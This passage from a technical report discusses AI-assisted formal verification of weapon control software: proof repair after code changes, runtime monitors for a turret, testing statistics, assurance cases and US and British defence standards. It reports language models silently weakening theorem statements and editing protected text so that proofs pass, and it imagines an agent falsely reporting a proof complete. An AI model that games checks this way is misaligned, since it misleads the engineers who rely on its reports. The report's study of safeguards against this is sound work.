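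The most detailed record concerns xv6, a small teaching operating system from MIT. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, had agents prove properties of the kernel's machine code. Any edit to the source moves addresses throughout the compiled program, so almost every update breaks unrelated proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human proof engineers would be willing to repair all these proofs after each recompilation.

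The project moved to a new version of the kernel 26 times. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two human prompts. The shortest took two minutes. The longest, in which the source code gained a new check and so the specification changed as well as the addresses, took 12.2 hours. The 25 updates with usable records took 39.5 hours in total, or 1.8 per cent of the agents' time on the project.

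Changes to the hardware model follow the same pattern. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated it three times. Two updates took 0.8 and 1.7 hours of agent time, but the one that required revising the proofs about page tables took 10.9 hours.

These times are not directly comparable with the seL4 figures, because the kernels, properties and changes all differ and most of the xv6 updates were mechanical. Still, the gap between a person-year and half a day is so large that maintaining a proof clearly takes less work than it did.

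*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes a closer parallel to firing on the move. CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, a program that frees memory other programs no longer need. It sorts objects by age and usually cleans up only the young ones. The original proof assumed that an old object never points to a younger one, which was true until a new feature let programs alter objects after creating them.

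OpenAI's Codex proposed a weaker invariant, which requires every pointer from an older object to a younger one to be on a list the collector consults. Wang judged this the right replacement, and Codex did much of the work of revising the proof to use it. The repair took 59.3 hours of active work over 12 days, with 415 human prompts.

The prover accepted the main theorem on 29 April 2026. Two days later, an audit found that the specification of the C code still included the old assumption as a precondition, left over from the earlier human proof. The result therefore applied only to memory without the pointers that the new feature creates.

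The same thing could easily happen to the turret. If an engineer leaves the old invariant as the precondition of `Start_Firing`, GNATprove will still pass the procedure, because it meets its contract whenever the old invariant holds. GNATprove would flag any verified code that calls the procedure without meeting the precondition. But if the call comes from a device routine outside SPARK, the tool reports nothing, and the proof applies only when the gun is not stabilising.

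Agents add the risk that they will change a statement to make it easier to prove. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) found that a language model did this silently. For the turret, an agent might add "if the vehicle is stationary" to the rule and then report that the proof is complete.

*CAPRI* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) tested a safeguard in which the developer marks the text the model may edit, the prover Isabelle checks the proof, and a separate program checks that the rest of the text is unchanged. In 180 attempts at 12 broken proofs, the models produced 138 valid repairs. Isabelle accepted another six in which the model had altered protected text, all from workflows that let the model edit the whole file. When the model could edit only the body of the proof, it made 29 valid repairs in 36 attempts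 and broke no restrictions, compared with 31 valid repairs in 36 for the corresponding whole-file workflow. Losing two repairs in 36 seems acceptable if it prevents the model from changing the turret rule.

Some broken proofs are trivial to repair. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) tested whether proofs survive when a program is reorganised without changing its behaviour. Many of the failures could be fixed by changing one name, so a count of broken proofs can greatly overstate the repair work needed.

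### Checking only the parts that changed

Even an unchanged proof takes computer time to check. A complete check of the xv6 development took about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. To avoid repeating long checks after every small edit, Kaashoek and Zeldovich built a tool that keeps the prover's state for each large file. When an agent edits line 9,000 of a file, the tool resumes checking from that line. The seL4 team runs all its proofs automatically whenever someone changes the code, which shows the parts that need repair. Klein and Kolanski add that the system records which version of the proof belongs to which version of the code.

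Neural networks are harder to treat this way because retraining can change every weight at once. A verifier can still reuse the plan of the old search, as *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) proposes. A verifier that proves a property by splitting it into cases builds a tree that records which units it split on. For an updated network with the same structure, the method starts from an adapted version of that tree instead of from scratch.

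The earlier example network with two units shows what this saves. Suppose retraining changes its output slightly to

*y* = 1.1 ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

The property is again that *y* is at most 2.5. A fresh search calculates bounds five times. The bounds for the whole region don't prove the property, so the search splits the region on the first unit and calculates bounds for each half. This proves the property for one half, and the search then splits the other half and proves the property for both parts. A search that starts from the three old cases needs only three calculations, which give maxima of 2, 2.2 and 2.2.

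If retraining had raised the first weight to 1.3 instead, the property would be false, because *y* reaches 2.6 when both inputs are 1. The verifier can reuse only the search order from the old proof and has to recalculate every bound with the new weights.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a method that records combinations of active and inactive units that cannot occur together and reuses them for related questions. This made verification up to 1.9 times faster. But the method works for a series of questions about the same network, because retraining may make a previously impossible combination possible.

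Reusing earlier proofs hardly matters any more for small networks. The best tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu cases in the 2026 competition within 116 seconds each, so repeating the full set after retraining would take less than six hours even if every case took the full 116 seconds. Reuse would help most with large perception networks, but the proofs for those networks establish the least useful property, that small pixel changes don't change the label.

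### DARPA's repair programme and the incubator trial

A US defence programme, Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems, explicitly aims to reduce the work of proof repair. DARPA's *PROVERS* describes a 42-month effort to give ordinary software engineers tools for designing software whose properties are easy to prove and for maintaining the proofs. The programme follows a smaller project, PEARLS, that tested machine learning for generating and maintaining proofs. A separate research centre is to measure the results.

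The INSPECTA project, which is moving drone software onto seL4, belongs to this programme. Cofer says its members want to make the kernel's proofs less dependent on experts. They split each proof into a general part and a part specific to one processor type. For a new computer, a tool would then extract the configuration values and check them against conditions that the general proof has shown to be sufficient. The University of Kansas is working on AI-based repair. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, aimed to demonstrate by September 2026 that it could re-verify operating-system components with little effort after someone swaps their policies. The project's final phase runs until September 2027.

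DARPA's programme page gives these aims but no measured savings, and the evidence so far comes mainly from small trials. The most relevant trial is from Collins Aerospace, which leads INSPECTA. *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Tahat, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) uses an infant incubator as its benchmark. The incubator's software controls the temperature and raises alarms, and its requirements fill 37 pages.

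They first gave a Codex model the requirements and asked it to write formal contracts. After more than 33 minutes and about 19 million input tokens, it had not finished one block of contracts. It kept confusing the required notation with an older one.

They then gave a model a set of reusable instructions drawn from contracts that had already passed verification. One instruction was to turn any sentence of the form "if this condition holds, the output shall have this value" into an assumption and a guarantee. The model also received error reports from the verification tools and could try again. In a test on repairing application code, it fixed about 17 type errors and kept working until the code passed every check, which took under 20 minutes and required only high-level approval from people.

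The two times don't measure a speed-up, because the failed run involved writing contracts and the 20-minute run involved repairing code. Tahat and colleagues also name different versions of the model before and after. The benchmark is a standard teaching example with a known solution, and an incubator, unlike a weapon, does not face an opponent. The trial does show that a model can use precise error reports to produce code that passes, and a turret controller's contracts would have to help in the same way.

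### Cheap proofs of the wrong statement

Several results from 2026 suggest that writing a proof will soon be a minor part of the cost of verifying software:

- The whole xv6 project took 102 days and less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus rented servers. It produced 1.6 million lines of proof for 6,657 lines of code and exposed 11 faults in xv6.
- *Specula* used AI to write models of 48 real systems and check them with a model checker. The median cost was $57 and 3.7 hours per system.
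- Anthropic's work on 123 open-source libraries produced 180 million lines of proof.
- The security company Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof covering a complete Linux program at the level of its machine code, for the type of processor in most desktop computers.

*Specula* (2026) matters most for existing weapon software. The BAE Systems group had no tool of this kind for its electronic warfare code. Building a model costs $57, so a team could afford a new one for every release. The check is still a search for faults in a model that an AI wrote, and someone has to make sure the model matches the code.

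Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that with proofs about machine code, nobody has to assume that the compiler is free of errors. However, every recompilation produces a new program that needs its own proof, which would be unworkable if existing proofs could not be repaired with little effort.

The specifications for the 180 million lines of proof reported in Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) were unusually easy to obtain. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the verified libraries already had fuzz tests, programs that feed them huge numbers of odd inputs and check for crashes. A tool converted these tests into formal statements, and Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a failure. It was already clear what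 counts as a crash, but the turret controller has no ready-made statement of when a slew begins.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models. They work for a verification company and so have an interest in this claim, but others' experience supports it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 test programs on real or emulated computers, compared the results with their hardware model, and found 35 discrepancies. For instance, their disk model carried out requests strictly in order, while the emulated disk could reorder them. No proof based on the model could have revealed this discrepancy, and correcting the model meant redoing the proofs of the disk driver.

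Faults can also lie in the software that a verified program runs on. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzz-testing a verified version of the compression program zlib. The test found a buffer overflow in the runtime system of Lean, the language in which both the program and its proof were written.

An agent can repair the turret proof in minutes after the army changes the ammunition, but only if someone tells it that the delay is now 15 milliseconds. Otherwise, it will produce a valid proof for the old ammunition. Faster proofs could make this worse if a passing check after every update persuades people that someone has also reviewed the assumptions.

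### The pace of military software

Military software now changes much faster than people can redo proofs by hand. In a strategy memorandum of January 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, set a target of deploying the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. In Ukraine, both sides often change their drones' software within weeks to get round new jamming. Software upgrades for the MQ-9 Reaper, by contrast, typically spend 12 to 18 months in testing.

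The 30-day target covers AI models for all kinds of military work, most of it unrelated to firing weapons. But a model that plans missions or labels images can easily end up supplying a weapon with targets. If one awkward change required as much proof work as seL4's reply capabilities, re-proving it within a month would take at least 12 experts, even if they could divide the work perfectly. An agent would need half a day if the change required as much work as the worst xv6 update.

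The assumptions are harder to recheck at that pace. Measuring how far the gun drifts on rough ground takes a vehicle, a range and a crew, and testing a new perception network takes labelled images from the places where it will operate. In war, an assumption can also fail without a software update. If the enemy finds a way to make the speed sensor read zero, the drive program will release the lock during a slew, and the proof will be out of date.

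A sensible design therefore keeps the parts that change often outside the proved part and behind fixed contracts. Radios, maps and perception networks have to change as the enemy adapts, but the lock, the bearing filter and the code for the firing circuit rarely do. A crew could receive a new perception network every three weeks and keep the same proved lock for years, as long as the ammunition, the motor and the processor stay the same.

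## Putting proofs, monitors and tests together and judging the result

A runtime monitor is a small proved component that permits or blocks an unproved component's outputs, as the target selector's bearing filter does. A more capable monitor also tracks the weapon's motion and can take control from the autonomous software. Haugh and colleagues quote an August 2018 Pentagon roadmap that recommends this kind of design for the most complex autonomous systems, because it lets engineers focus analysis and testing on a simpler, more predictable mechanism.

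### How early a monitor has to act

Suppose a command post stands near the gun and the barrel must never point at it. A learned tracking program steers the turret, and a monitor checks each of its commands. The monitor needs to know the angle *d* between the barrel and the edge of the forbidden arc, and the speed *v* at which the barrel is approaching that edge. Both can come from a position sensor on the turret ring, so the monitor doesn't need camera data or information about how the tracking program chose a command.

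If the turret brakes at *b* degrees per second squared, it needs *v*²/2*b* degrees to stop. It can therefore still stop in time as long as

*d* ≥ *v*²/2*b*

The monitor checks this every 50 milliseconds. It permits the tracker's next command only if the condition will still hold at the next check, even if the drive accelerates towards the command post at full power until then. Otherwise the monitor brakes.

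The condition is an inductive invariant, like the one for the turret lock. It holds at the start, when the turret is at rest outside the arc. Permitted commands preserve it by definition, and braking preserves it because the remaining angle is always at least the remaining stopping distance. The proof assumes nothing about the tracker, so it holds for any tracker, including one an enemy has taken over.

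At 60 degrees per second, with acceleration and braking both at 120 degrees per second squared, the turret could reach 66 degrees per second and cover 3.15 degrees before the next check. It would then need another 18.15 degrees to stop, so the monitor has to intervene 21.3 degrees before the edge. At 30 degrees per second, about seven degrees are enough. A fixed margin of 21.3 degrees would be safe at both speeds but would interrupt slow turns unnecessarily.

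These figures depend on the brakes slowing the turret at 120 degrees per second squared. If worn brakes manage only 100, the turret can end up 3.6 degrees inside the forbidden arc, even though the monitor has behaved exactly as proved.

### When stopping is dangerous

Braking is a good fallback for a turret that is about to point at a command post, but a poor one for an aircraft. A drone needs a fallback such as climbing to a safe height and returning to base, so its monitor also has to step in while enough fuel remains to do that. An interceptor missile in flight can't return, so its designers might have it steer towards empty ground and destroy itself.

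Holding fire can be the dangerous choice for a gun that defends a base. The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), allows for this in its glossary, which states that minimising failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". The directive still requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its commander's intended limits to end the engagement or request operator input before continuing.

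An opponent can also exploit the fallback. If a monitor blocks the gun whenever it receives a friendly radio signal, the enemy will try to copy that signal. Haugh and colleagues list resistance to such attacks among open research problems and note that the fail-safe systems themselves need verification.

The best-known monitor on a combat aircraft is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force has used on F-16 fighters since 2014, after years of flight tests. It acts as a check on the pilot, whose behaviour nobody can verify. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

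Its designers ranked their requirements: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and only then prevent collisions. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The system therefore starts its manoeuvre at almost the last moment when it can still prevent a collision.

The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. A cockpit recording published in 2016 shows one case, in which a student lost consciousness in a hard turn and the system pulled the aircraft out of a steep dive. Flight tests and service, rather than a proof, provide strong evidence that the design works in the situations it was built for, but this evidence does not cover a new radio mast missing from the map.

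### A monitored robot in a nuclear store

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, describe a monitor whose parts they did verify formally. Their four-wheeled robot inspects nuclear waste stores. It runs on the Robot Operating System, a widely used framework for connecting robot software, and has three relevant parts:

- **The navigation software** plans routes and sends speed commands. Nobody has verified it.
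- **The monitor** is a small rational agent with a single plan: if the laser range sensor shows an obstacle within 5 centimetres, order a stop.
- **The interceptor** passes the navigation software's commands to the wheels. If the monitor has ordered a stop, it sends a speed of zero instead.

A model checker confirmed that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped. Benjumea and colleagues also modeled the interceptor in Dafny. The prover automatically verified that, in the model, the interceptor sets every command to zero after a stop request and otherwise leaves commands unchanged.

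They then tested the robot in simulation, on a mission to visit three inspection points and return. The monitor intervened so often that they adjusted the navigation settings, and it still intervened several times. In the laboratory they moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving, and the robot stopped every time. They don't report the number of trials, so these results can't be used to estimate how often the monitor would fail.

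The study shows that a team can add a small verified monitor to ordinary robot software, but the verified properties are weaker than they first appear. The model checker cannot handle deadlines, so the proof covers only that the robot eventually stops, not how soon. At half a metre per second, the robot travels 5 centimetres for every tenth of a second of delay. The agent's plan also adds the belief "stopped" as soon as it sends the order to stop, so the property would hold even if the wheels kept turning.

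The interceptor passes commands on unless it receives a stop signal, so if the monitor crashes or loses its connection, the robot keeps driving unsupervised. This weakness would matter more on a weapon. A gun's firing circuit should instead stay open unless the monitor has sent a fresh permission within, say, the last 20 milliseconds, so that the gun could not fire if the monitor crashed. If the gun defends a base, a crash would leave the base without its protection, so the designer would probably want a second monitor ready to take over.

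### A monitor with the same mistaken picture

Benjumea and colleagues intend the monitor to have its own computer and sensors, but in their prototype it shares both with the navigation software. Laser range sensors often miss glass. If the prototype's laser sensor misses a glass door, the navigation software will plan a route through it and the monitor will permit the route.

Similarly, a weapon's monitor will permit a shot at a bus if it relies on the perception network's mistaken label. Haugh and colleagues point out that a monitor would have to intervene whenever the system misinterprets its surroundings, not just when it is about to move dangerously, and that these misinterpretations will not always be easy to detect.

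A monitor can catch the mistake only with different evidence, such as a radar measurement of the target's size or a list of protected sites with their coordinates. The F-16 system works for disoriented pilots because its map does not depend on what the pilot sees. A second sensor is not necessarily independent of the first, since fog can block the view of two cameras at once.

Suppose the target selector orders a wrong shot in one engagement out of 100, and the monitor misses one wrong shot out of 100. If their errors are independent, a wrong shot gets through once in 10,000 engagements. But if the monitor uses the selector's own label, it will miss nearly all of the selector's mistakes, and the rate stays close to one in 100.

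### What testing adds and what it costs

Under the 3/*n* rule, a team relying on testing alone needs about 30,000 representative trials without a failure to show that wrong shots occur in fewer than one engagement in 10,000. At 100 trials a day, that takes 300 days. If one trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the team needs roughly 47,000 trials in total, with no second failure. If the software changes in the meantime, the team must strictly start again unless someone can show that the change does not affect the result.

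Testing the selector and the monitor separately saves trials only if their errors are independent. It takes about 300 trials without a failure to show that an error rate is below one in 100, so 600 trials can show this for both components. If their errors are independent, multiplying the two rates gives a combined rate below one in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 trials to show by testing the components together. Without assuming independence, testers have to check directly that the monitor catches the selector's mistakes, which requires about 300 such mistakes with the monitor missing none. At one selector mistake per 100 trials, collecting 300 takes 30,000 trials.

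Testers can find mistakes faster by deliberately searching for them. Haugh and colleagues describe adversarial testing, in which a program searches for scenarios that make the system fail. One prototype, the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, puts the autonomous software in a virtual environment and finds the conditions in which it performs badly or reacts sharply to small changes. Testers then try the real system in those conditions. Someone who knows the mission still has to judge the results, because a weakness does not matter if it appears only in conditions that can't occur, such as heavy rain at −40°C.

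Trials chosen this way no longer represent ordinary use, so the 3/*n* rule does not apply to them.

Tests are most efficient when they check what a proof assumes. The turret proof assumes that a shot leaves the barrel within 10 milliseconds of the firing circuit closing. If 50 test shots all meet that limit, counting successes shows only that fewer than about 6 per cent of shots exceed it. Measuring each delay can give much stronger evidence from the same 50 shots. If the average is 8.0 milliseconds and the standard deviation is 0.3, the limit is more than six standard deviations above the average. This evidence applies only to that ammunition at that temperature, so the team should repeat the measurement with very cold and very hot rounds.

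The proof's list of assumptions can serve as a test plan. The proof covers every ordering of trigger presses and turn commands, so testers no longer have to look for rare ones and can spend the time testing its assumptions about brakes, sensors and ammunition.

### Fitting the evidence together

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its writers start with one main claim and divide it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a proof, a measurement or an inspection to support it. For the turret, the main claim might be that the gun will not fire while the turret turns, on a stationary mount and with two approved types of round:

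| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The control program obeys the turret rule | A proof that a computer has checked |
| The speed sensor and the shot delay stay within the limits the proof assumes | Measurements across the range of temperatures |
| The gun runs the program that the engineers proved | Build records and a cryptographic fingerprint of the installed program |
| The gearbox rarely slips, and the gun stops firing if it does | Inspections of the pins, and trials in which testers release the gearbox on purpose |

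If any of these claims is false, the main claim may be false too. If the inspections can't rule out one slip in every 1,000 hours, a better proof of the control program won't improve that figure. The Lohatla gun shows that the last row can matter most.

Dividing a claim this way also exposes gaps. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs and tests are not yet a full safety argument, which would have to define safe states, recovery procedures and what happens when a component fails.

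### What US and British reviewers require

Civilian standards offer few rules to borrow for autonomous weapons. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) surveyed standards for robots, cars, aircraft and medical devices, and concluded that most have little or nothing on autonomy or uncertainty. The international committee for robot standards excludes military robots. The paper also points out that certification is more a legal assessment than a scientific one, in which an independent body decides whether a system complies with the rules. A valid proof therefore helps only if the rules give it some weight.

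Directive 3000.09 requires "rigorous" hardware and software verification and realistic tests against opponents who adapt for every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon it covers, but it does not mention formal proof. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. A gun that defends a base against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision does not need that approval, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for other weapons in cases of urgent military need.

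The rules on changes come closest to the language of model checking. Changes made after initial operational testing must be verified and tested to show that critical safety features still work. Testers must identify any new "operating states", and a change to the "state transition matrix", which describes how the weapon can move between states, may require testing the whole system again. Letting the turret fire on the move would change the matrix because it adds a new kind of transition. A team that already has a formal model could use it to list the new states, although the directive does not require one.

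The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the update as a rewrite of a text last updated in January 2023. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing and verifying national security AI within 120 days. It requires rigorous verification but, again, does not mention formal proof.

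*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the new version should explicitly cover software that selects targets and assigns them to many weapons, rather than focusing on the drone or the munition. That would close a gap, because a verified interlock does not check what the gun is aimed at.

Any of these rules also needs people to apply it, and checking whether a proof's assumptions hold for a real gun takes more expertise than checking that a test report exists. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the Pentagon office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026.

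DoDM 5000.101, the Defense Department's December 2024 manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, covers operational and live-fire tests. A proof can help testers decide what to test, but it cannot replace these tests. For major programmes, US law requires operational testing before full-rate production, and an assessment based only on modelling, simulation or analysis of design documents does not count.

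MIL-STD-882E, the US military standard for system safety, grades software by how bad an accident could be and how much control the software has. For the highest grade, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. The standard does not require formal proof, but a proof could form part of that analysis. Software that could kill someone can drop to a lower grade if independent mechanisms would catch its errors, which gives designers a reason to add monitors.

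DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main standard for civil aircraft software, accepts formal proof but does not require it. Developers can use proofs in place of some reviews and tests if the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false. They must also describe and justify every assumption, and must still run some tests on the real hardware. Of the US documents here, DO-333 most clearly allows proof to count as evidence, but it was written for civil aircraft and does not cover ground-mounted guns.

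In 1991 Britain's Ministry of Defence issued an interim standard, 00-55, that required formal specification and proof for safety-critical software in defence equipment. In 2004 a new edition of Defence Standard 00-56 replaced such detailed instructions with a requirement for a safety case, an assurance case about safety. Suppliers may now offer a proof as evidence, but they can also make their case in other ways, so reviewers have the harder job of deciding whether the evidence is good enough.

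Britain's newer rule for military AI, JSP 936 of November 2024, sets a standard of "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. A proof can support part of that standard, for example by showing that pressing the abort button always interrupts the firing circuit.

### Reviewing a claim that an interlock is verified

If a supplier tells a review board that "the firing interlock has been formally verified", the board should ask at least six questions. The answers below are invented, but most of the bad ones are based on mistakes that engineers have made in real projects or could easily make with the turret.

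| Question | An answer that passes | An answer that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Which property did you prove? | "From the moment the firing circuit closes until the shot leaves the barrel, the turret never moves faster than 0.05 degrees per second relative to its mount. We also proved that the gun eventually fires if the operator keeps the trigger pressed and the turret stops." | "The interlock is safe." |
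| Which model did you use? | "Trigger presses and turn commands can arrive at any moment, and the turret coasts after the motor cuts out. We proved that every step of the program matches a step of the model." | "The standard simulation model, in which the turret stops when the motor does." |
| What did you assume, and who checked it? | "A shot leaves within 10 milliseconds. The army's own range measured this for both approved rounds, hot and cold. It also tested the speed sensor against a separate instrument." | "The usual assumptions. Our software team agreed on them." |
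| Which version does the proof cover? | "Release 4.2. The fingerprint of the program on the gun matches the one we built from the proved source code." | "Release 3.8, but the changes since then are minor." |
| Which tools and parts do you trust? | "The prover, the compiler, the processor's lock instruction and the sensor driver. The code contains no statements that tell the prover to assume something, and another company has rerun the proof." | "The tool reported success." |
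| What did you not prove? | "Anything about target recognition, the gearbox or firing on the move. The safety case covers the gearbox separately." | "Nothing. The whole system is verified." |

A proof of the turret rule for release 3.8 may not hold for release 4.2, because moving a single line of code can break the rule. The supplier can settle this quickly by rerunning the proof on release 4.2. A supplier that can't do so within a few days probably does not maintain the proof.

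A bad answer about assumptions takes longer to fix, because someone has to fire the gun and take measurements. Until then, the board could approve the gun for trials on a range but not for service. If all six answers pass, the board can accept the claim for a stationary gun with the two approved rounds, and should write those limits into the approval. Mounting the gun on a vehicle would need a new review.

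The board can also test the proof without reading it. It asks the supplier to put a known fault into a copy of the program and run the prover again while the board watches. For example, the faulty copy might release the lock when the motor cuts out instead of when the turret is at rest. The proof should now fail at that step. If it still succeeds, the property may define "turning" as "the motor is on", or the model may never let the gun fire. In either case the board should reject the claim, even if the supplier answered all six questions well.
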